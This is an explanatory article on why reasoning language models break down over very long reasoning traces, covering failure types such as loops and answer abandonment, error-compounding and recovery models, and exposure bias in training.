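# How reasoning models lose coherence in very long reasoning traces

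## Long reasoning traces and the ways they break down

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks results and drops approaches that fail. This kind of reasoning has made models much better at mathematics, programming and science. Traces now often run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and some of them lose coherence over such lengths. A model may repeat one sentence until it reaches a length limit, stop following a condition of the problem, contradict an earlier step, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers want to know how these failures grow with length, what causes them, and what they mean for AI systems that work alone for hours or days.

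### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This sequence, called the context, contains the user's question and everything the model has written so far. If the 500th token completes a wrong sum, that sum is part of the input for every later token. The model cannot delete the error and can only correct it by writing more text.

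Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The usual alternative is to pick a token at random, weighted by probability, with a setting called temperature, T, that controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the more probable token's share approaches 100%, which amounts to greedy decoding.

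Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can trap a model in a loop. When the most likely continuation of a paragraph is the same paragraph again, greedy decoding repeats it every time, while random sampling sometimes picks a different word and breaks the loop. NVIDIA's model card *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, for a small open reasoning model, recommends a temperature of 0.6 and warns that greedy decoding can cause "endless repetitions".

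A model ends its output by producing a special end marker, but it may never produce one. Operators therefore set a token cap, a length at which the software cuts the trace off. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that a model can reach the cap before it has written any visible answer, so the customer pays for reasoning and receives nothing. It advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start. Researchers also cannot tell from a cut-off run how much more text the model needed, as Moon (2026) notes in *The Price of Thinking*. A trace that was 500 tokens from its end looks the same in the record as one that would have continued indefinitely.

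### How developers train reasoning models

Training starts from a base model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Two methods then turn it into a reasoning model, and most developers combine them.

In distillation, a student model learns to predict, token by token, traces that a stronger teacher model has written. Many small open models in the research literature were trained this way. OpenThinker3, for instance, learned from traces written by QwQ-32B.

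In reinforcement learning the model writes its own traces, and a program checks the final answers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, set out the widely used variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question the model writes a group of responses. Each response *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and from the rewards the program computes an advantage

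*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the mean reward in the group and *σ* its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. With a reward on the final answer alone, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a trace that ended well gets the same push as the step that solved the problem.

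DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable reasoning model with openly readable traces, was trained using both example traces and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The Chinese company DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and correct format. As training went on, responses grew longer and the model began to go back over its own text with phrases such as "wait". The traces were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained a second model on example traces, including filtered and corrected ones from the first, and applied reinforcement learning again. The second model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of the base model on these and 200,000 other examples, then applied a last round of reinforcement learning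 to produce R1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes training on examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant approach today.

### How long the traces are

OpenAI's guide, which covers its current GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Measurements from 2026 are consistent with this range and extend above it. Moon tested three commercial models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American high-school mathematics contest. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) used 113 mostly unsolved research problems. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) asked models to prove formally that two differently written programs always compute the same numbers.

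| Task | Model | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (Moon) | Claude Sonnet 5 | median about 3,100 to 3,400 (reasoning only, where the model reasoned at all) |
| Research problems (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | mean 22,200 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | mean 37,100 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | mean 80,300 |
| Program equivalence (Lin and Chen) | MiniMax-M3 | median 60,800 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | median 78,900 |
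| | GLM-5.2 | median 114,000 |

None of Moon's 360 main runs reached the 64,000-token cap. In Lin and Chen's test, which had a cap of 131,072 tokens, the software cut off 19 of 200 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 by MiniMax-M3 and 71 by GLM-5.2. The other runs stopped on their own, but nearly all of them failed too, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved nothing. A long trace can end in failure without losing coherence, because the task may have been too hard for the model.

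Outsiders cannot read the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models, though they can see how many tokens it takes. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to reasoning in its Claude models, customers get at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw text. Detailed studies of what goes wrong inside a trace therefore mostly use open models, many of which are smaller and older than the best models.

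### The failures

One small problem can illustrate all of these breakdowns. How many three-digit numbers contain no zero and have digits that add up to 9? If the first digit is 1, the other two add up to 8, which gives seven numbers, from 117 to 171. A first digit of 2 gives six, and the count keeps falling by one until a first digit of 7 gives only 711. The answer is therefore 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28.

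In a loop, the model repeats the same text within one trace. For example, it writes "the other two digits add up to 8" over and over until it reaches the length cap. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) detected loops automatically in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by flagging any response in which the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times.

Such a count misses semantic circling, in which a model returns to the same ideas in different words. Here the trace restates one fact three ways (a leading 1 leaves 8 to share out, the last two digits must supply the missing 8, and *b* + *c* = 8) but never lists the pairs. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 persistently returned to problem formulations it had already explored, and called this rumination. Circling can also turn into a loop. Pipis and colleagues observed this in the smallest OpenThinker3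 model on a contest problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model repeatedly derived, in varying words, that each word is a sorted pair, then got stuck repeating a single statement and never moved on.

Suppose a model is asked how many three-digit numbers have no zeros and digits that add up to 9. The correct answer is 28. A trace loses a constraint when it continues as if one of the problem's conditions were absent. For example, the model might include numbers with zeros, such as 108 and 180, and arrive at 45. A trace loses an intermediate result when a value from an earlier step is later changed or left out. For example, the model might find that seven of the numbers begin with 1, but use eight in the final sum and get 29.

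A trace contains a contradiction when two of its statements cannot both be true and the model withdraws neither. For example, the model writes early on that the first digit is at most 7, then a few thousand tokens later adds a case for a first digit of 8. An open correction ("that was wrong, the first digit can only go up to 7") does not count as a contradiction, and such corrections are much of what makes long traces useful. A model can also notice a contradiction without fixing its cause. In another trace that Pipis and colleagues describe, the model made a mistake in a divisibility test, ran into a contradiction and started over, only to repeat the same mistake and reach the same contradiction several times.

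Answer abandonment means reaching a correct answer and then finishing with a wrong one. The model has 28, raises the question whether 117 and 171 are "really" different, and settles on 7, the number of combinations when order does not matter. (*Abandonment* has another sense in *Know When to Stop* (2026), a study of training against overthinking, where it refers to dropping an approach. That is often the right thing to do.)

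The last type of breakdown is failure to stop. The model reaches 28, confirms it by listing the numbers and then with a formula, starts over from the last digit, and is still checking when it hits the token limit. A loop can also run until the limit, but a trace can fail to stop without repeating a line. Researchers use the broader term *overthinking* for any reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping, whether it does harm or only wastes tokens.

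Papers define "loop" differently, so two published loop rates may measure different events. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) divides loops into numerical and statement loops. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a "reasoning loop" is a repeated return to a starting point already shown to be wrong in the trace, a definition that covers a good deal of semantic circling.

### Text the model wrote and text it received

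A context can also be long because the user supplied a long document. A model may make mistakes with it, such as missing a fact on page 200, but these don't change the document. A mistake in a reasoning trace, however, becomes part of the text that later steps depend on. Only text the model wrote can feed its errors back to it, even if that text comes from an earlier turn. Recent OpenAI models, for example, by default reread their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, which can bring back old errors.

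In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested this feedback directly. They took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, all with wrong final answers. In each trace, they found an approach the model had tried and abandoned, then had the model continue from that point eight times, with the failed attempt either left in or cut out. R1 reached the right answer in 9.7% of continuations when the last failed attempt was left in and in 23.8% when it was cut. Cutting either the first or the last failed attempt raised both models' accuracy by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points.

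The cut also made the text shorter, so this comparison alone cannot separate the harm of an error from the harm of length. A third version, which replaced the failed attempt with a brief summary, helps a little. For R1, the summary kept most of the gain from the cut. For gpt-oss-120b, even a brief summary of the first failed attempt did nearly as much harm as the full attempt. The model scored 29.5% with the summary, 28.1% with the full attempt and 36.4% with neither.

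### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

The main difficulty in studying long traces is that hard problems produce both longer traces and more errors. Suppose a model writes about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% right, writes about 20,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right, and that length has no effect on accuracy within each group. In the pooled results, long traces would fail far more often, even though cutting them short would not improve accuracy.

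*DoubtLess* (2026) reports that 13% of runs reached a cap of 32,768 tokens on AIME 2025, 3% on AIME 2024 and none on AMC 2023, an easier contest. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what characters in a story believe, and finds that errors cluster among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. The paper presents this as support for the view that long reasoning itself causes a collapse, but the same pattern would appear if harder questions led to both longer responses and more errors.

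One way to control for differences between questions is to compare traces on the same question. Feng and colleagues had ten models write 16 traces per question, subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, and correlated the results. For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct, especially on harder mathematics. A study of three small Qwen3 models by He and colleagues found the effect concentrated in questions that a model answers correctly between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct response and was lower for shorter and longer responses. Length hardly mattered on easy and very hard questions, though accuracy can vary little when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

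Even this comparison doesn't establish whether length causes failure or results from it. A trace that takes a wrong turn early will often be longer because the model tries to recover. Feng and colleagues also drew 64 responses per problem and found that picking the shortest improved accuracy for most models, which they count as causal evidence. But picking among finished traces doesn't change any of them, so the result shows only that length predicts failure. Averages over the traces still running at a given length can also mislead because of the survivor effect, since the easy problems have already dropped out.

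### What each kind of study can settle

Analyses of collected traces show which failures occur in models as people use them, and how often, but they are the studies most exposed to confounding by difficulty. Records of agents (systems that use tools over many steps towards a goal) come closest to the long tasks that matter in practice, but so many things vary at once that researchers can rarely attribute a failure to one of them. Benchmarks that lengthen the required reasoning while keeping each step equally hard come closer to isolating the effect of length, though they can show how fast accuracy falls more often than they can explain why.

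To establish a cause, researchers have to change one factor and hold the rest constant. Controlled experiments do this, but often with small models and artificial tasks, so the cause they find may not operate in large models on real problems. Researchers can also measure a model's internal state to locate when a failure begins, and if altering that state changes the output, they can identify part of the mechanism. Testing a remedy shows whether it works, but success does not prove the diagnosis behind it. Pipis and colleagues found that a higher temperature removes most loops but does not correct the learning errors to which they attribute the loops. Theorists derive what follows from stated assumptions, such as a fixed chance of error at every step, but experiments have to test whether real models meet those assumptions.

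## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

The simplest theory of long-run failure treats a trace as a chain of steps, each with the same chance *p* of being right however long the trace gets. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the model never repairs an error, so a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting all *t* steps right is then *p*ᵗ.

Setting *p*ᵗ equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to *s*:

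*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times as long. Requiring higher reliability shortens the run considerably. At 99.9% step accuracy, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 690 steps without an error, but a user who wants a 99% chance gets only about ten steps.

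### Two readings of the same formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a March 2023 slide deck that errors accumulate in auto-regressive models, which write one token at a time. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan with a learned model of the world. LeCun (2024) repeated the argument at Harvard in the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". He was still making it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

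Counting in tokens makes the argument very severe. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a trace of 20,000 tokens would come out right about twice in a billion attempts. Reasoning models do reach right answers after traces of that length. Either their error rate per token is tiny (below about 1 in 29,000 for an even chance of success) or one of the assumptions is wrong. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

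In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to argue that progress can seem to stall on short benchmarks while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. Raising step accuracy from 95.8% to 97.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 16 steps to 32, and the next doubling takes an even smaller gain. A defender of LeCun's argument, quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic: halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, which can't be determined from the formula.

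### Only some tokens are decisive

Suppose that in the digit problem the model writes "the other two digits add up to 8". The 8 matters, because the count depends on it. If the model had written "remaining" instead of "other", nothing would have changed. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this difference into the formula. Of *n* tokens, *k* are decisive and have an error rate *e*₁, while the rest have a much lower rate *e*₂:

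P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If every token is decisive, meaning that an error there ruins the trace, a 10,000-token trace with an error rate of 0.001 per token succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. If only 500 of the tokens are decisive, it succeeds 61% of the time.

Success at 100,000 tokens depends on how *k* grows with length. If decisive tokens remain 5% of the text, there are 5,000 of them and success drops to 0.7%. If *k* grows with the square root of length, there are about 1,580 and success is 21%. If *k* stops at 500, success stays at 61%. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that *k* grows more slowly than length, but they acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data. The measurements they cite, mostly of ordinary text, put the share of decisive tokens at roughly 5% to 10%. If that share stayed fixed as length grew, success would still decay exponentially,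 only more slowly. The growth of *k* probably differs between tasks. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a thousand correct sums, whereas a proof may depend on a few ideas and a lot of routine algebra.

### Recovery

The earliest objection was to the assumption that errors are permanent. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, Gwern pointed out that a model can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. Another commenter accepted this but argued that any gap between the model and human writers still compounds. The model's text therefore becomes exponentially less probable as human writing, and its input becomes less and less like its training data. The post's author replied that a text can be very improbable as human writing and still make sense at every step.

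A chain with two states shows how much recovery can do. At each step a run that is on track goes wrong with probability *q*, and a run that is off track gets back with probability *r*. In the long run the flows in the two directions balance, and the share of runs on track settles at

*r* / (*q* + *r*).

With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2 per step, the share of runs on track is 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%, after a thousand steps or a million. Without recovery, only 0.004% would still be on track after a thousand steps. In both cases, about half of runs make their first error within 69 steps, so a benchmark that stops counting at the first error can't measure recovery. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes fitting both this chain with recovery and the *p*ᵗ curve to models whose steps a strict checker accepts or rejects,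 but it reports no results.

Some errors can't be undone, especially when a model acts on the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these by adding a third state, permanent failure. In its example, a clean run has a 0.03 chance of picking up an error at each step, and each step spent with an error carries a 0.05 chance of permanent failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a recovery rate of 0.25, about 60% do. Survival still decays exponentially with recovery, because one error in six becomes permanent before the model fixes it. At the same rates, about 1% of runs would survive 1,000 steps.

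Evidence on how often models recover without outside help is mixed, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, possibly because its remaining errors were harder. These figures come from old models and count whole answers, so they can't be used as recovery rates per step.

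Software around a model can also supply the correction. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gives every move to a fresh model call with a short context, and samples answers until one leads all others by *k* votes. If a single vote is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong rival, the right move wins with probability

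1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The real system made no errors. This works because the puzzle splits into steps known in advance and the right move is the most likely answer at each one. An unreliable model can therefore be part of a very reliable system, but this result doesn't show that the model could write one unbroken trace of a million steps.

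### Errors that become more likely with length

Step accuracy may also fall as the trace grows. Suppose the error rate starts at *a* and rises by *b* with every step. The chance of an error-free run is then approximately

exp(−*at* − *bt*²/2),

and the squared term takes over as *t* grows. With *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.00001, the 50% point falls from about 693 steps to about 286. By then the error rate has risen only from 0.1% to just under 0.4%. After 1,000 steps a constant error rate leaves a 37% chance of a clean run, while the rising one leaves about 1 in 400.

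Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, fitted this model to puzzles in which a language model must reorder a row of items by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, they estimated a starting error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At that rate, accuracy falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected a constant error rate. Across twelve models, including the reasoning model o3, accuracy fell to 50% after 19 to 31 steps.

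The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo and colleagues inferred the errors at each step from accuracy on puzzles of different depths instead of measuring them directly. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps also takes more searching than one that needs 10, so each step may be harder. They attribute the rise to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, spreading more thinly as the text grows. But they calculate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise.

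*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) derives a critical length by modeling how far a run deviates from the ideal path, rather than treating the run as simply right or wrong. Each step transforms the deviation left by earlier steps and adds noise. If each step passes on 90% of the earlier deviation, the spread of deviations levels off, but at 110% it grows without limit. Applying a theory of this kind therefore requires measuring whether real reasoning steps shrink or amplify earlier mistakes.

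### A claimed limit on all unbroken reasoning

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that every unbroken trace becomes unreliable beyond some length, even on a task with no choices to search through. The central quantity is the decision advantage, *ρ*, which measures how much better than a coin toss an ideal observer could identify the right conclusion from the model's internal state alone. It ranges from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty).

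Liao assumes that the state has finite precision, that every step adds noise, and that the model follows a single path without backtracking, resets or outside signals that clear up the accumulated uncertainty. The proof itself uses one further assumption, called contraction. Take any two probability distributions over the model's possible states. One step must bring them closer together by at least a fixed factor *η*, which is less than 1. After *L* steps the remaining difference is at most *η*ᴸ times the original one, and so

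*ρ*(*L*) ≤ *ρ*₀ exp(−*γL*), with *γ* = −ln *η*.

The advantage must fall to a chosen threshold *τ* or below by the critical length *L*\* = ln(*ρ*₀/*τ*) / *γ*. For example, if *η* is 0.99, an advantage of 0.9 shrinks to 0.1 or less within about 219 steps.

The exponential decay follows directly from contraction, which Liao assumes rather than derives from how any real model works. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because a model's context keeps the question word for word. Two runs that began with different questions therefore remain distinguishable as long as the questions fit in the context. If the state includes the context, *η* is 1 for those runs and the theorem predicts no decay. A model may well use the question less effectively as its trace grows, but researchers would have to measure that.

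The conclusion also doesn't apply to models that correct themselves, because the theorem excludes backtracking. For such models, contraction need not be bad. The two-state chain above contracts quickly, since the difference between runs that start on track and runs that start off track is multiplied by 0.79 at each step. Soon 95% of both are on track. The chain loses the effects of its past errors, whereas Liao's theorem concerns a process that loses information about the right answer.

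Liao's experiments don't settle this question. One, a simulated walk along a line, was designed to isolate the effect, but the paper describes the set-up and reports no results. In the other, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o moved through a text adventure game, and agents explored more when the software periodically reset them and removed repeated moves. But the software stored and reused the model's choice for each combination of room and available actions, so no long trace built up and the test can't show what happens inside one.

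### Constant, rising or falling error

The chance of getting through *N* steps without failure is the product of (1 − *λₜ*) over those steps, whatever the cause of failure. Here *λₜ* is the hazard, the chance of failure at step *t* given no earlier failure. The theories differ over how *λₜ* changes as *t* increases, and the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons gives a simple way to test them.

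| Error per step | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.1 |
| Rising from 0.001 by 0.00001 a step | 2.1 |
| Falling, with accumulated risk growing as *t*⁰·⁷ | 5.0 |
| Constant within each task, but 0.001 on half the tasks and 0.01 on the others | 4.1 |

The evaluation group METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which measures task length by the time humans need. This ratio suggests a falling hazard, but the average hazard can fall without any run becoming safer as it goes on. In the last row of the table, which gives a similar ratio, the average falls from 0.55% at the start to about 0.16% after 300 steps because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easier ones.

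A curve of success against task length can't separate a real decline in hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about Toby Ord's analyses of agent data. Ord suggested a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), then concluded in 2026 that the hazard declines. A good fit to constant error is also weak evidence if it has been compared with only a few other curves. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that constant error fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but compared it only with a straight line and a sudden drop.

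Experimenters can separate two causes of falling accuracy by controlling the history a model sees. If the history contains no mistakes and accuracy is still lower at step 500 than at step 5, length itself reduces accuracy. If accuracy falls only when the history contains mistakes, errors are causing more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and found both effects in models that answered without reasoning first. Self-conditioning alone would leave the error-free horizon unchanged, because the history contains no mistakes until the first error. Researchers therefore have to keep measuring step accuracy after that error to detect self-conditioning.

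## Theory: why training leaves a model unprepared for its own long output

Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in a model's context lead to more mistakes. One explanation is how models are trained. In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict each token from text that someone else wrote, but when it answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to other people's text. A separate mismatch is that a trace can be longer than anything the model read or wrote in training.

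### How exposure bias arises

When a model learns from an example trace, the training program gives it the first 500 tokens and scores its prediction of the 501st. The program then supplies the real 501st token, whatever the model predicted, and scores the prediction of the 502nd. Researchers call this teacher forcing. A wrong prediction increases the loss at that position but does not affect the next prediction.

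In use, a model has to continue from its own earlier tokens instead of the real ones. Suppose all the traces of the digit problem it learned from correctly find seven numbers beginning with 1, but it writes "eight". It must now continue a text unlike any it learned from, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and another mistake takes it further from familiar text.

Reasoning traces complicate this account because they include the teacher model's mistakes and corrections, and the student learns from those corrections. But a small student makes mistakes that a strong teacher rarely makes, so the traces contain few examples of how to correct them.

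### The worst case: a bound from imitation learning

Researchers who train machines to copy an expert's actions encountered this problem before it appeared in language models. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees mostly the middle of the road, so it has few examples of how to recover once it drifts to the edge. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error from such drift can grow with the square of the number of steps.

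Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a simple form. Let *ε* be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert gets into, *T* the number of steps, and 1 the highest possible cost of a step. Then

extra cost ≤ *εT*².

With *ε* = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the chance of making any mistake while following the expert's path is at most 0.1. In the worst case that mistake spoils all 1,000 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Real tasks can come close to this bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example whose formula matches a learner that copies a yes-or-no value from step to step and occasionally flips it. At these settings the formula gives about 47 wrong steps.

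Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), has the learner act for itself. The expert then labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on these labels along with the earlier data. For a learner with error rate *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ *uεT*,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right at once, *u* is 1 and the expected extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 100 for pure imitation.

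The comparison may overstate DAgger's advantage, because one error rate is measured on the expert's path and the other on the learner's own. A learner that errs once in 10,000 steps on the expert's path might err once in 100 on its own, which would raise DAgger's bound from 0.1 to 10. If the expert could not repair a mistake either, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to *εT²*. Practice on its own output therefore helps a model most on tasks where a good solver could still recover from the model's mistakes.

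### When imitation avoids the quadratic cost

The quadratic bound assumes only that the learner is usually right at each step. Language models train on a stricter measure, the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The sum of these losses over a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole text, so training pushes the model to match entire sequences.

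*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that with this loss, the number of examples required need not grow with length. The result requires that a model of the chosen type could reproduce the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does when only the final answer counts. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. Simpler tests on text generation mostly gave the same result.

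A small student often cannot reproduce a large teacher exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that in this case error again grows with length. They measure error as the squared distance between the texts a model produces and those it should produce. Even when some model of the student's type has an error of at most *ε*², next-token training can settle on one whose error grows in proportion to *ε*²*H*, where *H* is the length of the text, until it reaches a ceiling. They also proved that, in the worst case, error grows at this order under every training method that adds up token-by-token losses, even if the learner practises on its own output.

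Together these theorems predict that copying traces works well when the student can match the teacher, and gets worse as traces get longer when it cannot. Pipis and colleagues found that distilled students loop far more than their teachers, which fits this prediction, although the theorems do not cover loops.

### Early remedies, and a dispute about whether errors grow

One way to prepare a model for its own mistakes is to include them in training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that randomly feeds the model either the real previous token or the model's own guess at each step. The share of guesses rises as training goes on. This method raised the score on a standard measure of image captions from 89.5 to 92.1, while feeding the model only its own guesses from the start lowered it to 49.7.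 Using random words in place of the guesses gave 90.9, so about half of the gain may have come from learning to tolerate noise of any kind.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this method. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is still "walk", so training teaches the model to write it twice. Their alternative, MIXER, begins with ordinary training, gradually lets the model continue from its own words, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the finished sentence for its similarity to a reference. With greedy decoding, it beat the other methods they tested on summarization, translation and image captioning. The sentences were typically 10 to 30 words long, so the results are weak evidence about errors that build up over thousands of tokens.

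Others doubted that the problem was serious. If exposure bias matters, a model should continue human text noticeably better than its own. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With openings of 20 to 60 words, continuations of human text scored less than 1% better than continuations of the model's own text on every automatic measure reported for these lengths, and the gap grew little or not at all as the openings got longer. Even after an opening of random words, the model went back to producing recognizable language, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

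Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with longer texts. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens and compared its predictions with those of a second GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, which they used as an approximation of an ideal model. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of length. Under greedy decoding, the total was 61% higher than it would have been if the error per step had stayed constant. This excess fell to 39% with random sampling at temperature 1 and to 25% at temperature 1.2.

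An excess of 61% is far below the worst case, in which the total at 512 tokens would be 512 times the constant-error figure. The stand-in writer also had little exposure to odd machine-written text, so its judgments are less reliable where errors accumulate. The two studies can both be right, since they measured different things at different lengths. Neither measured whether the text reached a correct conclusion. A calculation that continues smoothly from a wrong number usually ends with a wrong answer, even though an article that drifts off topic can still be a good article about something else.

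### Training reasoning models on their own traces

The same contrast separates the methods that developers now use for reasoning models. Write *s* for the text so far, *π*_T for the teacher's predictions and *π*_S for the student's. Distillation on a teacher's traces minimizes

average over *s* from the **teacher** of KL(*π*_T(·|*s*) ‖ *π*_S(·|*s*)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. On-policy distillation minimizes

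average over *s* from the **student** of KL(*π*_S(·|*s*) ‖ *π*_T(·|*s*)).

In one training method, the student writes a trace and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes this method as derived from DAgger and scheduled sampling. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on traces it wrote, but with less detailed feedback. Both methods should therefore reduce exposure bias, while copying a teacher's traces should not.

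Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for the mismatch in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on traces from larger models. They compared the student's next-token predictions when continuing its own traces with its predictions when continuing the teacher's. The two sets of predictions diverged more as the traces got longer, and the researchers interpreted this as exposure bias building up. This is weak evidence, because two sound solutions to the same problem also diverge in content, so even a perfectly prepared model would predict different next words when continuing each one.

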